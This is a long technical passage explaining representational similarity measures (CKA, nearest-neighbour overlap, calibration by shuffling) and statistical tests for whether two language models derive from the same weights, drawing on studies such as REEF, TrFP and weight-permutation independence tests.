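CKA is a global measure, since it depends on every pair of inputs, including those that a network places far apart. The main local alternative comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and the paper describes CKA's definition of alignment as very strict. It therefore looks only at each input's nearest neighbours, the k other inputs whose representations are most similar to its own. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common:

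overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over all inputs i,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in the two networks.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that two networks with one unit each process six pictures:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Lorry 1 | Lorry 2 | Boat 1 | Boat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

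In both networks, the nearest neighbour of each picture is the other picture of the same kind, so the overlap for k = 1 is a perfect 1. But A places the lorries between the cats and the boats, while B places the cats between the lorries and the boats, so CKA is only about 0.25.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has the same invariances as CKA. In the notation of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the representations of inputs i and j, and the squared distance between them is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Any transformation that preserves the dot products therefore preserves the neighbours. Uniform rescaling also preserves them, because it changes all distances by the same factor.

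### How much similarity does chance produce?

Zero is the wrong baseline for interpreting the score of 0.25 in the three-input example, because no reordering of B's activations gives a lower score. Of the six possible orders, two give a CKA of 1 and the other four give 0.25, so the average is 0.5.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the baseline rises with the width of the layers. They consider two layers, with d₁ and d₂ units, whose activations are independent noise with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between units. For n inputs, the expected value of CKA's numerator, after dividing by (n − 1)², is

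d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

Each of the d₁d₂ pairs of units will vary together slightly by chance. Some of these accidental relationships are positive and others negative, but squaring makes them all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly than the numerator. For Gaussian noise and two wide layers of d units each, the ratio of the expected values is about d / (n + d), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of 1,024 units would score about 0.5 and two layers of 4,096 units about 0.8, although the layers in each pair contain no information about each other.

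The problem remains when two layers share a signal. Gröger and colleagues also analyse this case, in which CKA would settle at some true value below 1 if the number of inputs were unlimited. They prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the layers get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the true value is. This happens because a limited number of noisy vectors in a space with very many dimensions are all nearly perpendicular and about equally long. Both tables of dot products therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and very small ones elsewhere, so they look alike.

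This casts some doubt on Kornblith and colleagues' earlier conclusion that wider networks learn more similar representations. They had observed that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Their conclusion may be right, but some of the rise could have come from the width itself.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the two networks have nothing to do with each other, each set of neighbours is a random choice of k from the other n − 1 inputs, and the expected overlap is

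k / (n − 1).

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is just under 0.01, however wide the layers are.

The number of layers matters as well. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Kessler's warning about trying one scoring rule after another applies here too, because the best of many chance results will look better than a typical one. If the models have L₁ and L₂ layers, there are M = L₁L₂ pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected highest score for unrelated representations is at most

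μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ reflects how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, but the second term is only about a quarter larger for the deeper models. An upper limit also doesn't prove that the score has to rise at all. For that, the group compared artificial models made of pure noise, and the highest CKA was indeed greater with 128 layers than with two.

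### Calibration by shuffling inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test like Kessler's, but they shuffle the rows of one network's table instead of a word list. One network's activations for the cat may then stand beside the other's activations for the lorry. They shuffle K times, with K between 200 and 500, and sort the K shuffled scores together with the real score s. The threshold τ is the score that about 5 per cent of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores. The calibrated score is

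max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the raw score s) / (K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles.

If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the search for the highest score must be repeated after each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of a model, search again for the best pair, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still left the score somewhat inflated.

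### Global and local convergence after calibration

They then repeated the comparison behind the Platonic hypothesis. The inputs were 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models processed the pictures and language models processed the captions, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each measure, Gröger and colleagues calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

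| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that already corrects for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, while the convergence of local neighbourhoods remains. The second row supports the claim about global convergence better than the linear CKA result does, since the linear CKA correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. They also tried a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs, and after calibration it showed no significant similarity for most pairs of models. The more capable models are increasingly similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

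*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the relevant distinction is whether a measure counts distances, not whether it is local or global. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap differ in both respects, so the paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, it joins all n inputs into a single network of n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also increased with capability, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

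They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t),

where D_A and D_B are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller t is stricter. If one distance is 10 per cent longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1 and 0.39 for t = 0.1. At t = 0.1, nearest-neighbour overlap kept 39 per cent of its calibrated value and tree overlap 35 per cent. Some loss is inevitable with a stricter rule, but the increase with capability also flattened out.

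There is good evidence that distances matter, but the tree is less global than it sounds. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total, so a close match with nearest-neighbour overlap is hardly surprising.

How local the neighbourhoods are matters more. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent, and in a collection that small the nearest picture to a sports car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) still compared ten neighbours but enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop. When the number of neighbours was instead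 kept at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The set of inputs partly determines what a score can detect, as a linguist's word list does.

### What a significant score rules out

The null hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues is that there is no relation between the two sets of representations beyond what each set is like on its own. Formally, if π is any reordering of the inputs, then

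P(X, Y) = P(X, π(Y)),

which means that the real pairing of the rows is no more probable than a shuffled one. The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they came in groups, such as several frames from each of several videos, the shuffle would have to respect the groups.

This hypothesis is not about where the networks came from. It was rejected for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, with both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, and most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can produce. Yet none of the vision models was made by fine-tuning a language model, or the other way round. A picture of a lorry and the caption "a lorry" have something in common, so the match between them is not arbitrary in the way Kessler's test requires.

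Two networks can get a high similarity score without having learned anything useful. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of image classifiers on 20 pictures. One pair, a trained model and a fine-tuned version of it, had a CKA of 0.95. The researchers made the other pair by adding so much random noise to every weight of the trained model that they treated the results as random networks. That pair had a CKA of 0.99.

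Cui and colleagues attribute the score to similarities among the pictures. Two pictures with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so the two networks' tables of dot products match. The width of the layers may also have raised the score, because there were only 20 inputs. Shuffling can correct for the width but not for the similarities among the pictures, because it breaks up the matches they cause along with any others. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, which lack the groups of similar items found in a set of photographs.

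Cui and colleagues instead measured how similar the pictures were to one another before they entered the networks, and subtracted the part of each table that these similarities could predict. The parent and child then scored 0.72 and the random pair 0.43, which is the right order, although 0.43 is still high for networks whose weights are mostly noise.

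## Is a high similarity score evidence that two models share an ancestor?

A permutation test estimates how often mismatched inputs would produce a score as high as the real one. Someone who suspects a developer of copying a model needs a different comparison: how probable the score would be if the two models had a common ancestor, and how probable it would be if they did not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio,

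LR = P(score | shared ancestry) / P(score | separate ancestry).

A ratio above 1 favours shared ancestry and a ratio below 1 favours separate ancestry. If the ratio is exactly 1, the score is no evidence either way. Even a very high score can have a ratio of 1, if models without a common ancestor are just as likely to score that high.

The probability that two models are related depends on both the ratio and how common related pairs are. Suppose that one pair in a hundred is related and that a score has a ratio of 20. The odds that the two models are related then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of only about 17 per cent.

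### Tailbones and torpedo shapes

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) uses this ratio in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* to analyse Darwin's argument that similar species have a common ancestor. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which is evidence of a common ancestor because humans have no use for them. Sharks and dolphins both have a torpedo shape, but this is almost worthless as evidence because natural selection would probably give large aquatic predators that shape whether or not they were related.

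Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put the argument into mathematics. Let p be the long-run probability that a species has a certain trait, t the time since the supposed common ancestor, and r the rate at which the trait changes. If two species both have the trait, then in their simplest model

LR = 1 + ((1 − p) / p) · e^(−2rt).

If the ancestor is very recent, the last factor is close to 1 and the ratio is close to 1/p. A trait with a probability of 0.01 then gives a ratio of about 100, while a trait with a probability of 0.9 gives about 1.1. Both ratios fall towards 1 as the ancestor becomes more remote. When the last factor is 0.5, they are about 50 and 1.06.

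A useful trait can still be good evidence of common ancestry. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and they could not live without one. Sober and Steel suggest that the code is strong evidence because selection has mainly kept lineages from changing it. In the formula, this lowers r without raising p. The torpedo shape is weaker evidence because selection pushes separate lineages towards it.

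Training can also make unrelated models similar. Two models may both place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries because their training pushed them both that way, so their agreement is weak evidence of shared ancestry. A property would be better evidence if training could have settled it in many different ways and later training seldom alters it.

Sober's argument is strongest when two species match exactly. Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, objects that most real similarities are a matter of degree, and that the result then depends on assumptions that are hard to justify. In one example, a bone is 1 cm long in one species and 4 cm long in another. If the possible range is 1 to 10 cm, the difference is no evidence either way. It favours separate ancestry if the range is 1 to 5 cm, and common ancestry if the range is 1 to 15 cm. The right range is unknown because nobody knows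 which anatomies evolution could have produced. The result also depends on the time since the split, because even a small difference counts against a very recent common ancestor.

Similarity between models is also a matter of degree, but researchers can measure how similar independently trained models usually are, and they often know how much further training a descendant has had.

### REEF and the inference from high CKA

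In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for developers who suspect that someone else's model derives from theirs. They give both models the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with true and false answers, and calculate the linear CKA between the models' representations. They treat a high score as a sign that the suspect model derives from the developer's and a low score as a sign that it is unrelated.

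The main experiment compared other models with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion weights. Models derived from it had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Layer 18 alone was enough to tell the two groups apart, with scores of 0.997 for derived models and 0.222 for unrelated ones.

Scores stayed high even after much further training. Llemma, a mathematical model, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a third as many as Meta had used for the original, but it still scored 0.996. OpenLLaMA and Amber have the same architecture as Llama 2 but were trained from scratch on other data, and they scored low, so a shared architecture did not explain the high scores. The gap between related and unrelated models varied with the inputs, from about 0.8 with TruthfulQA to 0.5 with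 ToxiGen, a collection for studying hate speech.

On these figures, a score above 0.9 would be excellent evidence of shared ancestry. But the denominator of the likelihood ratio comes from a few unrelated models, and later measurements of other models gave very different results.

### Unrelated models with high scores

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models, none derived from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. They again used 200 samples from TruthfulQA, but with debiased CKA, which corrects for layer width. The correction lowered the score for two unrelated sets of random numbers from 0.976 to 0.001.

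Every pair among the seven models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.774, compared with 0.798 for the two sizes of Qwen2.5. All 21 pairs would count as related under the threshold of 0.5 that Tang and colleagues take from REEF.

To find out how much of the similarity came from the models' design, Tang and colleagues kept the seven architectures but replaced all the weights with new random ones. Most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average fell to 0.46, although a few pairs remained fairly similar. So training accounts for much of the similarity, but not all. Some may come from the inputs, as Cui and colleagues found with pictures.

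The next experiment added the instruct version of each model, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This gave 7 related pairs (each base model with its own instruct version) and 84 unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues compared them at layer 18, as in REEF:

| Measure | Average of related pairs | Average of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

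Related pairs score higher on average than unrelated pairs, but the two ranges overlap. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B had a debiased CKA of 0.674 with its own instruct version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Alibaba developed both series, so their training data may well have been similar, but neither base model started from the other's weights. A score of about 0.68 is close to the average for unrelated pairs and well below the average for related ones, so if anything it favours separate ancestry, even though the first pair is parent and child.

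It is not clear why unrelated models scored so much higher here than in the original REEF experiments. The newer models may be more alike, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the results also differ for the same descendants of Llama 2. The developers of the Sheared-LLaMA models made them by cutting parts out of Llama-2-7B and, in most cases, training the result further. Zhang and colleagues report REEF scores of at least 0.92 for all six of these models, while Tang and colleagues found scores between 0.42 and 0.67 for five of them. Both groups used 200 TruthfulQA samples and layer 18, so some less obvious detail of the procedure probably has a large effect on the score.

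### Six methods with the same threshold

As an alternative, Tang and colleagues developed TrFP, which compares how representations change from layer to layer. Let h₀ be a model's representation of an input before the first layer, and let hₗ and hₗ₊₁ be the representations before and after some later layer. TrFP uses three numbers for each input and layer:

- the size of the layer's update, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector
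- the difference between this number and the same number for the previous layer
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖.

If the layer moves a representation of length 10 by 2, the update has a size of 0.2. If the previous layer's update had a size of 0.5, the second number is −0.3. Tang and colleagues then subtract the average over all inputs, so that a pattern common to every input does not dominate the comparison. After rescaling, they calculate the cosine similarity between the two models' sets of three numbers and average it over inputs and layers, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Because all three numbers depend only on lengths, the order of the units makes no difference.

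They tested TrFP and five earlier methods on 56 models, eight from each of the seven families. Besides base and instruct models, these included merged models and quantized ones, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Comparing the 14 base and instruct models with all the others gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. (PCS cannot handle the quantized models, so it has 84 and 588.) The last column below is the likelihood ratio for a score of at least 0.5, calculated from the two columns before it:

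| Method | What it compares | Average, related | Average, unrelated | Related pairs at 0.5 or above | Unrelated pairs at 0.5 or above | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0% | No false alarms |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that ignore the order of units | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 0% | No false alarms |
| REEF | Representations at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
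| CREF | Responses to selected concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 97.9% | 1.02 |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between conflicting prompts | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 71.4% | 1.40 |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 0% | No false alarms |

For these models, a REEF score above 0.5 is no evidence of ancestry, because every pair scores that high. This partly reflects the choice of threshold, since a higher one would have excluded some unrelated pairs. AttnDiff might do much better with a threshold of 0.9, given that its related pairs average 0.988. The overlap in the CKA scores is a more serious problem, because the unrelated Qwen3 pair scores higher than the related one and no threshold can classify both correctly.

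TrFP's perfect result is impressive but rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 combinations of families, and members of a family tend to behave alike. Even if one combination in ten would cause false alarms, a test with 21 combinations would find none about 11 per cent of the time.

The two methods that compare weights have the lowest averages for unrelated pairs. This is what Sober's argument would lead us to expect, since much about a model's weights depends on its random initialization and not on the task. Their weakness is that they miss some real descendants. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with models that other developers had derived from it:

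| Descendant | PCS | ICS | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (370 million further tokens) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Code Llama (500 billion) | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Llemma (700 billion) | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B (pruned, then trained further) | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.573 | 0.885 |

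Reordering a model's units can also hide its ancestry by lowering its PCS, without changing what the model does. After a combined reordering, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B had a PCS of only 0.04 with the original, while its ICS was still 1.

Even a simple comparison of weights can give very different results depending on the procedure. For WizardMath, another descendant of Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues report a PCS score of 0.025, while Tang and colleagues report 0.9996. Zhang's group put each model's weights into one long list and compared the lists directly. Tang's group first matched up the corresponding weights, which may explain the difference.

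### Convergence as the rival explanation

If unrelated models are so similar, the similarity must come from their training. The best-known account is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, which predicts that networks converge even when their training data and objectives differ.

Like the torpedo shape, similarity between models can come from convergence rather than shared ancestry. A high score could also become weaker evidence of shared ancestry over time. If capable models converge, unrelated models become more likely to score high with each generation, and a threshold that worked for the models of 2023 may produce false alarms for later ones.

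Researchers still disagree about how models converge. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge mainly in local neighbourhoods, while You's group argued in September 2026 that they converge in relations at every scale but not in distances. The group found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. Under its strictest requirement for matching distances, 86 per cent of these pairs were still significantly similar in their local neighbourhoods, but only 47 per cent were in the links of the minimum spanning tree.

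*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October, questions both conclusions. In You's tree measure, about 88 per cent of the links that a vision model and a language model share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is mostly local. The paper argues that Gröger's calibration can remove a real global trend. The calibration corrects the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the maximum expected by chance can differ between models. For the LLaMA-1 series, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers used a fixed layer, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They regard global convergence as an open question.

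The dispute matters for detecting ancestry because whatever converges least between unrelated models should be the best evidence of it. These studies all accept that models with no common weights often agree about neighbours, so shared neighbours are weak evidence. If distances converge less, closely matching distances should be harder to explain without a common ancestor. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives some theoretical support for this. In a simplified mathematical model, two learners with different training objectives converge on the same order of distances but not the same distances. However, several of the paper's predictions failed for real networks that did not meet its assumptions. CKA also depends on distances, yet it did not separate related from unrelated language models in Tang's experiments.

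### High, low and relative scores

A high score supports shared ancestry only to the extent that it exceeds the scores of unrelated models of the same generation on the same inputs. A debiased CKA of 0.75 is unremarkable for the models that Tang and colleagues studied. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 reached 0.99 in both research groups' experiments, while no pair of the seven unrelated base models got above 0.80 with debiased CKA. Shared ancestry is therefore probably the better explanation for a score of 0.99, unless the two models learned from the same corpus. As Gröger and colleagues point out, representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, so a cut-off such as 0.5 has no meaning until someone has measured both related and unrelated models.

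A low score is weaker evidence against shared ancestry the more the supposed descendant has changed, as in Helgeson's argument about time. Light fine-tuning hardly lowers CKA, so a score of 0.6 would be strong evidence against a claim that one model is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim of descent through heavy pruning. In Tang's measurements, one pruned and retrained descendant of Llama 2 had a REEF score of 0.42, lower than the score of any unrelated pair in the main comparison.

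Someone may also have lowered the score on purpose. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models with an added penalty for resembling the original under TrFP. Similarity fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the inputs the simulated attacker had used, but stayed above 0.5 on different inputs the owner had kept secret. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar attack on REEF ruined the model's ability to use language. A low score on published test inputs is therefore poor evidence that a suspect model was not derived from the original.

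Comparing scores with each other avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) collected 34 models, 22 of which had a documented parent, and used REEF to rank up to 19 candidate parents for each of the 22. REEF put the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. A random parent-child pair scored higher than a random pair from different families 96.8 per cent of the time, and higher than a random pair that was not parent and child 95.1 per cent of the time. REEF can therefore rank candidates well, even though a threshold of 0.5 made it useless in Tang's comparison.

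Zeng and colleagues' own method, BReF, measures how the probabilities of four possible answers shift after small changes to a multiple-choice question, and does not use internal representations. BReF ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases, but it was less reliable at separating parents from other members of the same family when they pooled all the models' scores. They warn that the score alone does not prove descent.

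Helgeson notes that biologists can work out which two of three species are most closely related without knowing the range of possible anatomies, and that uncertainty about the overall timescale doesn't change the ranking. But the comparison assumes that all three share an ancestor. Zeng and colleagues likewise knew that each of the 22 models had a parent on the list. If a developer had trained one of those models from scratch, one of the candidate parents would still have ranked first.

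## Which tests can show that two models began from the same weights?

By Sober's reasoning, the best evidence of shared ancestry is a property that could have come out of training in many different ways and that later training seldom changes. One such property is the order of a network's hidden units, which lie between its input and its output. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) based a statistical test on this order in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

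Their null hypothesis is that two models' weights are statistically independent. They treat random initialization as the only source of chance, so models initialized separately count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Rejecting this hypothesis is therefore evidence about where the weights came from, whereas rejecting Gröger and colleagues' null hypothesis is not.

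### The order of hidden units

A hidden unit has incoming weights, which determine what it responds to, and outgoing weights, which determine its effect on the next layer. If two units in the same layer swap places and take all these weights with them, the network still computes the same function. A layer with h units therefore has h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orders. Each of the 32 blocks in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, so the number of equivalent orders for a single block has more than 53,000 digits.

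Two independently trained networks may both learn a unit that responds to French words, but it could be unit 12 in one and unit 9,071 in the other. A fine-tuned model starts with every unit in the same position as in its parent. Further training changes the units' weights but not their positions.

CKA ignores the order of the units by design. This is useful for comparing what networks have learned, but it discards some of the best evidence about their ancestry.

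### Why the p-value is exact

The test depends on two assumptions about one of the models, A. Let θ⁰ be A's random initialization and π any reordering of its hidden units.

- The initialization is symmetric: θ⁰ and π(θ⁰) are equally probable.
- Training treats all positions alike: train(π(θ⁰)) = π(train(θ⁰)). Reordering the units and then training gives the same model as training first and reordering afterwards.

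Standard initializations satisfy the first assumption. The usual training methods satisfy the second because they apply the same rule to every unit, whereas a method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate it. If training uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, the equation does not hold for any single run. But Zhu and colleagues prove that the test is still valid if training treats the positions alike on average, and they note that developers of language models seldom use dropout now.

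The basic test then works as follows:

1. Choose a score for the similarity of A's and B's weights that compares unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
2. Calculate the score for the two models as they are.
3. Reorder A's units at random, without changing what A computes, and calculate the score again.
4. Repeat this T times.
5. Work out the share of the T + 1 scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. This share is the p-value.

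If A and B are independent, each reordered copy of A is a model that the same training was equally likely to produce. The original score is then equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 scores, so its chance of coming first is exactly 1/(T + 1). This symmetry determines the rate of false alarms, so nobody has to estimate it from a sample of unrelated models. The rate does not depend on the training data, anything about B, or the choice of score, although a badly chosen score may miss related models.

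A layer with four units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that each unit has two incoming weights:

| Unit | Weights in A | Weights in B | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | 6 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) | 6 |
| 4 | (0, −3) | (1, −3) | 9 |

The four units of A can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The original order scores 27, and the next best, which swaps units 1 and 2, scores 18. Because the original order ranks first of the 24, p = 1/24, or about 0.042.

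Now suppose that B was trained independently but learned the same four units because the task requires them. A score that ignores order would be just as high as for a real descendant. But under these assumptions, B's units would be in a random order relative to A's, so the original order would be the best match in only one case out of 24.

### From four units to thousands

With 99 reorderings, p cannot fall below 0.01, and more reorderings of a large model take a lot of computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a quicker version. For each block, they calculate the similarity between every unit of A and every unit of B, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. They then measure how close this pairing is to the original order with Spearman's rank correlation,

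r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the position of unit i and the position of its partner. In the example, every unit's partner has the same number, so r = 1. If the best pairing had swapped units 1 and 2, r would have been 1 − (6 × 2)/60 = 0.8.

If the models are independent, every order is equally likely to be the best pairing, so a standard formula converts r into a p-value without shuffling. Each block has its own arbitrary order, so p-values from different blocks are independent. Fisher's method combines them by adding their logarithms and comparing the total with the values expected by chance.

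### Twenty-one models and a leak

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture: six base models and 15 descendants of them. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The basic test, which used 99 reorderings and scored each pair by the distance between weights, gave every related pair the lowest p-value it could. The quicker version gave them p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. For unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

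One of the related models was Llemma, which ICS had failed to link to Llama 2 in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Earlier researchers had rejected plain distance as a sign of ancestry because some related models are farther apart than some unrelated ones. Comparing each distance with the distances for reordered copies of the same model seems to remove this problem, much as a baseline does for Ringe's totals.

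Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. By a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, Code Llama was farther from its ancestor Llama 2 than the independently trained Amber was.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Its p-value with Llama-2-70B was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while two other models with the same architecture had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. They conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2, although they acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between one model deriving from the other and both deriving from a third.

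For a stricter control, they trained two models with seven billion weights each from separate random initializations, on the same data in different orders. They compared the models at four points during training, the last after 18 billion tokens. The exact tests gave no p-value below 0.05. The training was short by current standards, but the guarantee for these tests comes from the symmetry and doesn't depend on the experiment.

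### A test that does not need the original order

The exact tests fail if the units are no longer in their original order or the two models have layers of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues developed another test for this "unconstrained" setting. In Llama models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up weights, and multiplies the two resulting activations. The test pairs the units of the two models by their gate activations, pairs them again by their up activations, and measures how well the two pairings agree. In related models, the pairings should agree even if the units have been reordered.

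But this test no longer protects against convergence. If two independently trained models had learned the same units, both pairings would find them, and the models would look related. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that this can't happen, so the result is not an exact p-value. It did behave like one for the 141 unrelated pairs, and it was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the concern applies in practice. They took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced the feed-forward part of one block at a time with a new one that started from random weights and learned to imitate the old one's outputs. In all 32 cases, the new part still matched its counterpart in Llama 2, with values below 10⁻²⁶. They present this as a strength, and it is one for detecting copies. But the new parts had not inherited their weights, so a match between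 two blocks in this test does not strictly prove that they began from the same weights.

The test can also show which parts of a model were inherited. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of blocks (32 × 28) and matched each of the smaller model's 28 blocks to a source in the larger one. The larger model's blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no counterpart, so Meta had apparently removed every sixth block starting from the eleventh. Meta had also reduced each block from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and the units kept in the first block seem to come from all over the original layer.

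For the still smaller Llama 3.2-1B, the test matched 13 of 16 blocks. The matched source blocks include 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, which suggests that the three unmatched blocks came from 24, 27 and 30, although the test did not detect this. The test could show inheritance in this much detail only because Llama 3.1 was available for comparison and did not have to be inferred.

All these tests require the weights of both models, which many companies keep secret. A high p-value also does not prove that two models are unrelated, because someone may have disguised one of them.

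### Three kinds of shuffling

Permutation tests for words, representations and weights all compare a real arrangement with shuffled ones, but what they establish depends on what was arbitrary to begin with:

| What the test shuffles | What is arbitrary | What rejection establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings in word lists | Which sounds express a meaning | The languages share some history, through descent or borrowing |
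| Inputs in representation scores | Very little, because both networks respond to the content of the inputs | The networks represent the inputs in related ways, whatever their origin |
| Hidden units in weights | Which position a unit has in its layer | The models' weights do not come from separate random initializations |

Shuffling hidden units is the closest counterpart of the linguistic test. A language could call a tree *strom* or *ets* equally well, and a model could detect French equally well with unit 12 or unit 9,071. When two languages or two models agree on even a few dozen such arbitrary choices, they probably share a common history.

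In some ways the test for models is better than the one for languages. Kessler had to remove words such as "cuckoo" by hand, whereas the positions of hidden units are mathematically interchangeable. Borrowing between languages can also produce a positive result, but a model that learns only from another model's outputs cannot pick up the order of the other model's hidden units, because the outputs are the same for every order.

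The tests also don't show what the ancestor's weights were. If A and B in the four-unit example are siblings, the first unit of their parent may have had the weights (3, 0), (2, 1) or something else. The p-value would still be 1/24 if every weight in both models were ten times larger, just as nonsense words with the right initials left the p-value of the five-word example unchanged.

The common ancestor may be a set of random initial weights rather than a trained model. Computers generate these weights from a number called a seed, so two developers who happened to use the same code and seed could start from identical weights. The test would then correctly show that their models were not independent, although neither developer had copied anything.

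### Traces of the random initialization

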